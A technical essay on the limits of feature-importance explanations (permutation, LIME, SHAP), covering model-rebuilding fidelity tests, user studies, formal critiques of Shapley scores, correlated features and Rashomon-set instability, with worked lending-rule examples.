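A score computed only from a model's inputs and outputs cannot reveal its internal computation. If two models give the same output for every input, any procedure that only submits inputs and records outputs will produce the same scores for both, given the same data and random draws. This applies to permutation scores, LIME coefficients and Shapley scores computed by filling in missing features from a background dataset.

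The two trees for the routing rule, for example, start with different tests. The three-node network has no first test, since a computer could evaluate its first two nodes in either order. Yet each feature has a permutation score of 0.25 in all three models.

Impurity scores and some versions of TreeSHAP can differ between equivalent trees, but the difference doesn't show how the trees are structured. In the four-leaf tree, the impurity ranking is the reverse of the order in which the tree tests the features.

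Whether the internal computation matters depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know what would change a refusal needs to know only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, because any model with the same input-output function would treat the applicant the same way. Developers who want to repair a model need to know which part to change. Examining the internals may also help when there are too many possible inputs to test, because it can reveal a part of the model that handles rare cases before such a case occurs.

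Methods that inspect a network's internals start from the values its nodes compute. Barez and colleagues trace this work to the 1980s and describe a 2014 study in which the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers later trained small classifiers, known as probes, to test whether a layer's values contain information about a property such as sentence length. Finding this information does not prove that the network uses it, so researchers also intervene on parts of the network and observe the effect.

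If a researcher holds the output of the first node in the three-node network at 0, the network declines every salaried applicant, and its decisions on everyone else stay the same. This shows that the first node is the part that approves salaried people. The researcher could not learn this by changing only the inputs S, I and G, because the trees respond to those changes in exactly the same way and have no such node.

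### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

A ranking is a heavily compressed explanation, and the scores and curves behind it contain more. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of a model they contain. Their test is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, where cⱼ(xⱼ) is the effect of feature j at the value xⱼ, and add up the effects:

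g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + … + cₘ(xₘ).

The constant a sets the average level and is the only number they fit. They score g by R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that g reproduces on held-out cases. A perfect copy scores 1, a constant prediction at the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Two of the four methods Selbæk and Hammer compare produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows, for each value of a feature, the average prediction if every case had that value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in prediction across narrow intervals of the feature, using only the cases that fall in each interval. SHAP and LIME produce separate scores for each case, so they sort the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value and average the scores within each group. They first convert LIME's coefficients, which are slopes, into contributions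 by multiplying each one by the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

The lending rules are simple enough for the same test. For the routing rule, the partial dependence curves add up to 0.5 × I + 0.5 × G, the same formula as the equal-weight linear fit, so R² is 0.5. For the voting rule, each "yes" adds 1/4 to the average approval rate and each "no" subtracts 1/4, and R² is 0.75. Rounding the sum to the nearer class reproduces every decision of the voting rule, as expected for a rule that counts "yes" votes.

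Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no other sum of single-feature effects could do better. In that case, each partial dependence curve equals the average prediction among cases with the given value, and the remainder consists of interactions uncorrelated with any function of a single feature. Any additive description would therefore miss half of the routing rule, as these curves do.

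Their experiments used 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 cases and 5 to 57 features, and 9 synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlations and interactions. They trained four kinds of model on each: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, another type of smooth classifier. They repeated this for 20 random splits into training and test data. The table shows the average R² on the real datasets.

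| Explanation | Curves as they are | Curves rescaled to fit the model | Curves with shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

SHAP ranked first, with statistically significant leads over ALE and PDP, which were too close to each other to rank. LIME's fitting method shrinks the slopes, so its curves had roughly the right shape but too small a scale. This is why LIME improved most when Selbæk and Hammer fitted one coefficient per feature.

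The last column is the most relevant to rankings. For it, Selbæk and Hammer kept the values of each curve but assigned them to the wrong feature values, so the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. A feature with large effects kept them, so a ranking by the size of the effects would have changed little. Yet the rebuilt predictions were worse than a constant guess. The good results in the first column depend on the shapes of the curves, which a ranking discards.

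SHAP and LIME need an averaging step that the other methods do not, and this step may account for most of their fidelity. To check, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's own predictions in the same way, without using any explanation. After rescaling, these curves reached 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. The explanations did better, though the difference for ALE was not significant at the 5% level. The narrow gap suggests that much of the fidelity comes from knowing how the average prediction varies with each feature.

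SHAP's lead depended on correlated features. In the five synthetic designs with independent features, it was slightly worse than PDP every time, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. On the real datasets, it was better in 12 of 13 cases and by 0.096 on average. Partial dependence, like shuffling, creates unrealistic combinations of feature values when features are correlated. Smooth models can produce extreme predictions for such combinations, whereas trees can only return values from their leaves. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this explains why, at a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the PDP results by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests, though they did not test the explanation directly.

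They also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of real data. This is hard to reconcile with their results on real datasets, where rescaling raised the average for PDP from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. They excluded one real dataset because PDP failed so badly on a single model that the result dominated the averages, and they acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

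A further comparison measured how well the rebuilt predictors recover the true classes, using AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The original models averaged 0.917, SHAP's curves 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the outcomes 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the small gap favours accurate opaque models with explanations. But AUC can stay high even when the curves lose much of the mechanism. For the routing rule, the sum of the curves has an AUC of 0.875 even though it gives half of the applicants the same undecided score of 1/2. The performance of the directly trained additive model also suggests that the datasets may have been easy to describe additively. Curves for pairs of features could capture some interactions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

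Selbæk and Hammer used damaged curves to test common quality measures for explanations. A good measure should rate the original curve higher than the damaged one. Their own measure did so in 96.7% of comparisons, and the best established measure in 98.0%. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations with relevance concentrated on a few features rated the damaged curve higher about two thirds of the time. A short list of features that looks decisive is therefore no evidence that the relevance scores describe the model correctly.

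### What people infer from relevance scores

A person reading relevance scores may apply knowledge that an additive formula lacks, or may introduce mistakes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 online participants and a simulated classifier whose exact rule the researchers knew. Participants saw a fluctuating curve with a heatmap that highlighted the segment relevant to the classification. The class was A if the segment contained an added peak and B if it contained an added valley. The heatmap did not show which shape led to which class, so participants had to learn this from 20 training examples with feedback.

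With fully correct heatmaps, participants correctly predicted the class in 69% of 20 new cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 participants could name the rule afterwards, although 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of cases correctly, 11 described a wrong pattern or none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it, and random fluctuations made some cases ambiguous even for someone who knew the rule. Still, the rule had only one condition, and most participants did not recover it from correct relevance information. When the highlighted area overlapped the true segment by only 70%, accuracy fell to 54%.

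The format of the scores affects how people reason with them. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared unsigned scores, which show only how strongly features support the prediction, with signed scores, which also show features that count against it. The 335 participants had to predict a model's output for wine quality, income or forest type from five features. *CoAX* inferred each participant's strategy by fitting cognitive models to the answers. People who saw signed scores added them up. People who saw unsigned scores used a mixture of strategies. Between 22% and 35% apparently ignored the scores and relied on a few feature values, while 3% to 7% looked for patterns in the scores alone.

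Participants did best when they could see signed scores, but this is weak evidence that they understood the mechanism. Because the scores add up to the prediction, participants could mostly read the answer from the longer side of the chart. The trials without scores are a better test. In these trials, participants who had trained with either kind of score generally did better than those who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model that they could apply to new cases.

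People also draw conclusions that relevance scores do not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed lay participants charts of Shapley scores for a neural network that rated applications for a higher credit limit. All nine people they interviewed correctly identified the most important features, but four also took the sign and size of a score as evidence of what would happen if the feature increased. One participant assumed that features with negative scores must have low values and that the applicant should raise them, which is the same mistake as advising the applicant without a salary or guarantor to earn more.

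Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, some of whom saw Shapley scores and others a different type of explanation. Some questions, such as what the applicant should change, could not be answered from the chart, and every question offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the chart of Shapley scores and a brief note about it answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised unanswerable questions as such only 28.7% of the time.

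Practice with a chatbot that explained the limits of the chart raised this figure to 49.7%. A second version, which also supplied another explanation that did answer the question, raised it to 65.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose as well, to about 80%, which suggests that participants were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often regardless of the question. Many misreadings seem correctable, though even with the second version, about a third of answers to questions the chart could not answer were still wrong.

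Professional users may know more about the subject, but scores do not necessarily improve their decisions. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of Shapley scores with no explanation. None of the versions improved performance, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The experiment measured decisions, not understanding, so it does not show that the analysts misread the scores. To decide better, they needed to recognise when the model was wrong, and a list of the features behind a prediction may not help much with that.

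In an earlier experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) explained decision trees and logistic regressions to 200 people in four ways, including feature importance scores and a display of the model's structure. Participants understood the information in the scores more easily than the structure, but they were also more likely to infer things that the scores did not contain, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. The comparison is inexact because each format had its own test statements, which may have differed in difficulty. The result is still plausible, since someone who sees only a bar chart has to guess the thresholds and the order of conditions that a tree displays.

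## Shapley scores that conflict with the decision tree they explain

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, who work on formal explainability, argue that Shapley scores can mislead even a careful reader, because the scores sometimes contradict what the model's structure plainly shows. Huang and Marques-Silva first made this case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and the group has since extended it in a series of papers. Most of their examples are small decision trees, where anyone can check which features settled a prediction.

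### The argument

The argument begins with a requirement that Létoffé and colleagues place on any relevance score for a single prediction:

a feature's score is 0 if and only if the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

The next premise is that Shapley scores based on average outputs, the kind that SHAP approximates, break this requirement. They assign nonzero values to some features that belong to no minimal sufficient set, and zero to some features that do belong to one. The conclusion is that the scores can lead people to examine features that played no part in a prediction and to overlook features that did.

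Calculation confirms the second premise. The conclusion depends partly on a definition, since Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" whenever they violate the requirement. The counterexamples are also calculations, so they don't show how often readers draw wrong conclusions. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the requirement is reasonable.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) defend the logical definition of relevance by noting that an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the features in some minimal sufficient set stay fixed. They also object to superfluous parts in explanations, much as Marques-Silva objects to redundant tree paths.

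Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add an argument from adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that get a different class. They prove that a minimal alteration never changes an irrelevant feature. This makes the requirement more intuitive but gives it little independent support, because a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that flips the prediction. Someone who doubts that these sets define importance therefore has no new reason to accept the requirement.

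### A tree whose deciding feature scores zero

The main example of Létoffé and colleagues has three features. Features 1 and 2 are 0 or 1, and feature 3 is 0, 1 or 2. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the 2024 journal version of the report by Marques-Silva and Huang, supplies a hypothetical setting, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes part in. Feature 1 records whether the student is an honours student, feature 2 whether the household is urban, and feature 3 whether the subject is humanities (0), arts (1) or sciences (2). One way to draw the model is:

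```
Honours student (feature 1)?
├── yes: 1
└── no:  Arts student (feature 3 = 1)?
         ├── no:  0
         └── yes: Urban household (feature 2)?
                  ├── yes: 7
                  └── no:  4
```

Take an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, which is the input (1, 1, 2). The tree predicts 1. Being an honours student guarantees this prediction by itself, and changing the other two features can't alter it. If all 12 combinations of values are equally likely, the average outputs for each set of known features are:

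| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley formula gives feature 1 a score of

1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.

Feature 2 changes the average only when no other feature is known, so its score is 1/3 × (5/3 − 17/12) = 1/12, or about 0.083. Feature 3 scores 1/3 × (1/2 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 5/3) = −0.5. The only feature that matters to this prediction scores exactly zero, so it ranks last by absolute value.

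Feature 1's score of zero depends on two leaves that this student could never reach. If those leaves output a and b instead of 4 and 7, the score is (18 − a − 2b)/36, which is zero only when a + 2b = 18. Changing the 7 to a 6 would raise it to about 0.056. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) say openly in *The Explanation Game* that they construct examples this way, adjusting outputs in parts of the feature space that have no bearing on the prediction until the averages produce the scores they want.

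The example also treats the outputs as quantities. That makes sense if they are counts of activities, but not if 0, 1, 4 and 7 are just class names, because renaming a class would then change the scores. An analyst could instead explain the yes-or-no output "class 1 or not". The tree then reduces to feature 1, the scores are 1/2, 0 and 0, and the conflict disappears.

Conflicts do occur in genuine yes-or-no classifiers, however. Marques-Silva and Huang describe one with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. If all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is features 2, 3 and 4. Yet feature 1 has the largest score, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and its score reflects that increase.

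Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument that a reader looking for the reasons behind a 0 should consider only the negative scores, which here belong to the three relevant features. Their reason is that feature 1 can neither secure the prediction nor help to change it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, so checking the signs would not always help.

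Létoffé and colleagues extend the objection to models with numerical features and outputs. Their first model uses different formulas for different inputs, and its output jumps between them. For the input (1, 1), only feature 1 is relevant, but its Shapley score is 0 and feature 2's is 1/2. Their second model has no jumps and is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Feature 1's score is again 0, although its value alone guarantees the output.

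The continuous example also shows a weakness in the logical definition. When feature 1 is exactly 1, feature 2 has no effect. But with the constant that Létoffé and colleagues choose, if feature 1 is 0.9, raising feature 2 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. A small measurement error in feature 1 would make feature 2 relevant. It seems harsh to call a score misleading for giving feature 2 some credit when it matters almost everywhere around the input.

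### The same conflict in the routing rule

The routing rule breaks the requirement without any specially chosen outputs. For an applicant with a salary and a high income but no guarantor, the Shapley scores are 1/4 for S, 3/8 for I and −1/8 for G. The salary and the income guarantee approval, so the lack of a guarantor could not have affected the decision. The negative score comes entirely from orders in which the guarantor answer becomes known before the salary answer:

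| Already known | Approval rate before | Approval rate after learning "no guarantor" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| I | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| S and I | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The opposite conflict occurs when the applicant has all three features. Salary then scores 0, as calculated earlier, even though salary and income form a minimal sufficient set.

The scores break the requirement for all eight applicants. For four of them, an irrelevant feature scores 1/8 or −1/8, and for the other four, salary is relevant but scores 0. Ranking the features by absolute score is more reliable, because an irrelevant feature always comes last, below both relevant ones, though the zeros for salary could still mislead a reader.

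### How often the conflicts arise

Marques-Silva and Huang computed the scores and minimal sufficient sets for all 65,534 non-constant functions with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The table shows how many functions have each conflict for at least one of their 16 inputs.

| Conflict | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
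| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% |

These shares are smaller when we count inputs instead of functions. An irrelevant feature ranks first for 1,664 of about 1.05 million inputs, or 0.16%, and an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at most 10% of inputs. Nonzero scores for irrelevant features occur in almost all of these functions, but the serious error of ranking such a feature first is rare.

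Neither way of counting shows how often these conflicts occur in trained models. The survey gives every possible function equal weight, and most of these functions have no regular pattern, whereas models are trained to fit patterns in data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with such conflicts exist for any number of features above two or three. The conflicts are therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof doesn't give a rate for trained models. A later journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, reports that the failings are "routinely observed in ML classifiers".

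### Scoring sets by what they guarantee

The proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with

v(T) = 1 if the features in T are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's corrected score is then the share of orders in which it completes a sufficient set. Marques-Silva and colleagues compare this to measures of voting power, which credit a voter whose support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For the honours student, the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0.

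For the applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor, the sufficient sets are S with I, I with G, and all three together. The six orders give:

| Order | Feature that completes a sufficient set |
|---|---|
| S, I, G | I |
| S, G, I | I |
| I, S, G | S |
| I, G, S | G |
| G, S, I | I |
| G, I, S | I |

The corrected scores are 1/6 for S, 2/3 for I and 1/6 for G. Without a guarantor, approval depends on having both a salary and a high income, so whichever comes second completes the set, and the scores are 1/2 for S, 1/2 for I and 0 for G. The requirement holds in both cases, as Létoffé and colleagues report for corrected scores in general. Renaming the classes does not change the scores.

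But the correction discards information. Corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature made approval more or less likely. They also don't depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income except people with a certain fraud code, which one applicant in a million has. For an ordinary applicant with a high income, the only minimal sufficient set is the income together with the absence of the code, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2. The code's average-based Shapley score would be close to zero. An auditor checking for exceptions may want to know about the code, but most people would find it odd to score it as highly as income.

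The corrected scores also don't help to recover the mechanism of the routing rule. Averaged over the eight applicants, they are 1/3 for each feature under both the routing rule and the voting rule. The mean absolute Shapley scores, by contrast, differ between the two rules.

The requirement also does not determine how to rank the relevant features. Huang and colleagues list several other scores that respect logical relevance, including some that do not use the Shapley formula. One could, for example, calculate the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature. For the applicant with all three features, this gives 1/2, 1 and 1/2 instead of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both scores rank the features in the same order here, but the requirement gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers over the other.

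### Comparing the two scores on data

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores from random orders of the features. They used 50 test cases from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in two rankings, then the top two, and so on up to the top five. The first comparison gets half of the weight, and each later one gets half as much as the one before.

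The table shows the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by signed score and by absolute score. The last column is the average overlap of two random rankings, calculated from the measure's formula.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Signed | Absolute | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
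| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
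| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. That describes MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but it is too strong for the whole table. The overlap is high for both decision trees, and on every tabular dataset it exceeds what random rankings would give. Ties make the comparison less exact, since many features can share a corrected score of zero.

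Marques-Silva and colleagues also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. The settings appear to explain this, because with these weights a measure that stops after five features cannot exceed 0.97. For iris, which has four features, the limit is 0.94. The highest overlaps on corral, mux6 and iris equal these limits, so in some cases the two programs agreed completely on the features compared.

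A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean SHAP broke the requirement, either, because two rankings can order the relevant features differently while both put the irrelevant ones last. SHAP also only estimates Shapley scores, and Marques-Silva and Huang reported in 2023 that its estimates had little or no correlation with the exact values in their tests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of a different definition and a poor estimate. Counting how often SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one would have been a more direct test.

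nuSHAP has a limitation of its own. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a complex model can take too long, so the program checks only a sample of inputs, which in this experiment was the sample that SHAP had drawn. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the case on those features gets the same prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but they acknowledge that its explanations are accurate for the sample and may not fully reflect the model.

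For the routing rule, suppose the sample contains every kind of applicant except salaried people with a low income. For the applicant with all three features, a salary alone now seems to guarantee approval, and so does a guarantor alone. The corrected scores become 1/2 for S, 0 for I and 1/2 for G, so income falls from first place to last although the model is the same. On MNIST, nuSHAP used about 2,900 sampled images to represent all possible combinations of 784 pixels, so many sets of pixels may have looked sufficient only because the sample contained no counterexample.

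### Do Shapley scores answer a different question?

The main reply to the objection is that Shapley scores divide up the difference between the prediction and the average output, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out, and were never meant to identify what guarantees a prediction. The honours student's prediction is 1 and the average is 17/12, so the scores must add up to −5/12. Learning that the student is in the sciences lowers the expected number of activities from 17/12 to 1/2, because only arts students can have a prediction of 4 or 7. On this reading, a score of −0.5 for the subject is sensible.

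Linear models also support this reply. If missing features take values from the whole population, the Shapley score of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. A person with exactly average income therefore scores zero for income, however large the coefficient. Income is still logically relevant if a different income would change the output noticeably. Shapley scores would therefore fail the requirement even for linear models, where their meaning is clear and they are easy to check against the coefficients.

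Raskutti and colleagues support the reply with a more general result, showing that the meaning of a zero Shapley score depends entirely on the value function. A zero can describe what a feature reveals about the output, how setting the feature affects the output, or how much the feature reduces prediction error. Even then, it may not be a reliable test of irrelevance. Marques-Silva and colleagues agree that the value function causes the conflict, and they defend the Shapley formula itself. The disagreement is over whether the average output is an acceptable value function.

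Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that the two measures may not be comparable. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance and relevant ones should have some. This restates their requirement, and someone who wants to know how a case differs from the average has no reason to accept it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how facts in a database contribute to the answer to a query, is closer to the critics' position. It proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value to address the drawbacks of SHAP scores.

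A weaker defence of SHAP relies on its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 thesis that acknowledges the criticism but points to SHAP's extensive use and its contributions to discoveries published in leading journals. They respond, correctly, that popularity can't establish rigour. Useful discoveries could show that the scores often lead researchers to something worth checking, but not that a particular score correctly describes the prediction it explains.

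The reply that the scores answer a different question rebuts the claim that they are wrong, but it does little to justify using them as reasons for decisions. For example, the routing rule declines an applicant with no salary, a high income and no guarantor, yet income has a Shapley score of 1/8. A letter saying that income "counted in your favour" would be true of the lender's expectations before the other answers were known, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about how to get approved.

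## Correlated features and rankings that change when a model is retrained

Most of the scores calculated so far assumed that S, I and G are independent, but real features are usually correlated. This creates two problems for rankings. First, shuffling one of two correlated features produces combinations of values that never occur, so the score partly measures how the model treats impossible inputs. Second, when two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either of them, so their order may depend on which model the developer happened to get.

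### Shuffling creates impossible inputs

Shuffling can produce cases such as retired children and people who left school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). Training doesn't teach a model to handle such cases sensibly, because its errors on them never count, but the permutation score includes those errors.

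Suppose that guarantors sign only for people without a salary. Half of all applicants are salaried, half of the others have a guarantor, and income is independent of both. A second rule approves everyone who has a guarantor and requires both a salary and a high income from everyone else. It disagrees with the routing rule only about salaried applicants with a guarantor and a low income, and no such applicants exist.

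Shuffling G gives a guarantor to a quarter of the salaried applicants. The routing rule ignores these new guarantors, so G's score of 0.25 comes entirely from applicants without a salary. The second rule now approves the salaried applicants who have a new guarantor and a low income. They make up 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16 of all applicants, so G scores 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. The two rules therefore give G different permutation scores even though they make the same decision for every real applicant.

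A conditional permutation score avoids this by drawing the new value only from cases that match on all the other features. Nobody with a salary has a guarantor, so G stays the same for salaried applicants. G therefore scores 0.25 under both rules.

Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so analysts need another model to predict the feature from the others. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) refers to this requirement in its subtitle with the phrase "No Free Variable Importance". Fisher and colleagues describe a method that predicts the feature, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the range of the data. To prevent this, they replace each value with a normal score, the point on a bell curve with the same rank, before shuffling the errors, and then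 convert the result back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. This method suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no answers, which have only two ranks.

They also propose two scores. One uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. The other borrows from accumulated local effects and moves each case only to the ends of a narrow interval around its actual value.

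Ordinary training can also produce the kind of model described earlier, in which two copies of an irrelevant feature cancel out. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and permutation rated both features as relevant. The conditional score and LOCO both identified only X₅ as relevant.

Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero conditional score implies that the feature is associated with the outcome given the other features, even if the features are correlated. A nonzero permutation score does not guarantee this. But the conditional score does not show whether the model uses the feature. Like the LOCO score, it is zero for an income column that has an exact copy, even if the model uses that column.

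### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley scores involve the same choice, because the value function can fill in unknown features from the whole population (interventional) or only from people who share the known features (conditional).

Take a lender who approves everyone with a high income and looks at nothing else. Half of the applicants have a salary, and a high income is more common among them (three quarters) than among the rest (one quarter). For an applicant with a salary and a high income, the approval rates and scores are:

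| Value function | Nothing known | S known | I known | Both known | Score of S | Score of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The conditional version gives salary a score of 1/8, even though this lender's model doesn't use it, because people with a salary are more likely to have a high income. The interventional version gives salary a score of zero, but when a model uses both features, this version has to evaluate it on unrealistic combinations of them.

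*True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports the same effect for a linear model of five-year mortality, based on health records of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional scores still assigned relevance to body mass index because it is correlated with features in the model. Such scores would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but they could help an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a sensitive attribute from other features.

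Researchers disagree about which version should be standard. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because, they argue, impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

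*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, which seems right. Its loan experiment, described earlier, favoured interventional scores. A second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditional scores also credit genes that the lasso dropped.

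### Four equally accurate models

A lasso's choice among correlated genes is partly an accident of the sample, and another model could predict just as well with different genes. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues later used the term Rashomon set for all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. With a tolerance ε, the set contains every model f for which

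loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(best model).

In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) constructed an example they call the Rashomon quartet. They generated 1,000 cases with three features, each pair correlated at 0.9. The outcome was sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise, so it did not depend on x₃. They then fitted four models, each of which explained 72.9% of the variance in separate test data, with a typical error of 0.354.

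| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | largest effect | less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | small, negative, not significant |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | the only feature used | unused | unused |
| Random forest | about twice as strong as the others | positive effect | positive effect |
| Neural network | joint largest effect | joint largest effect | effect changes direction |

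The forest assigns importance to x₃ because its random subsets of features sometimes leave out x₁, and x₃ is a good substitute. The tree doesn't use x₂ because x₁ gives slightly better splits and the tree reaches its maximum depth before x₂ becomes useful. Accuracy doesn't show which of these descriptions is correct.

Biecek and colleagues designed the data and chose the settings so that the four models would perform equally well. The quartet therefore shows that such models can differ, but not how often they do. The comparison uses partial dependence, which includes unrealistic inputs, so some of the differences, such as the network's odd response to x₃, may involve cases that rarely occur. In all four models, no feature matters more than x₁. A complete reversal of the ranking requires two features that are closer in importance.

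### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Let φⱼ(f) be the score of feature j in model f. The properties are:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model f.
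- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, some model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose two such features, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) in one model and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′) in another.
2. A complete ranking puts one feature above the other. Suppose it puts j above k; the opposite case works the same way.
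3. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′.
4. If it is faithful, it must put k above j for f′, which is a contradiction.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem with no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. The proof is short because the property already assumes that two models disagree about the order of a pair of features, and no single fixed order can match both. The more important question is when training produces such models.

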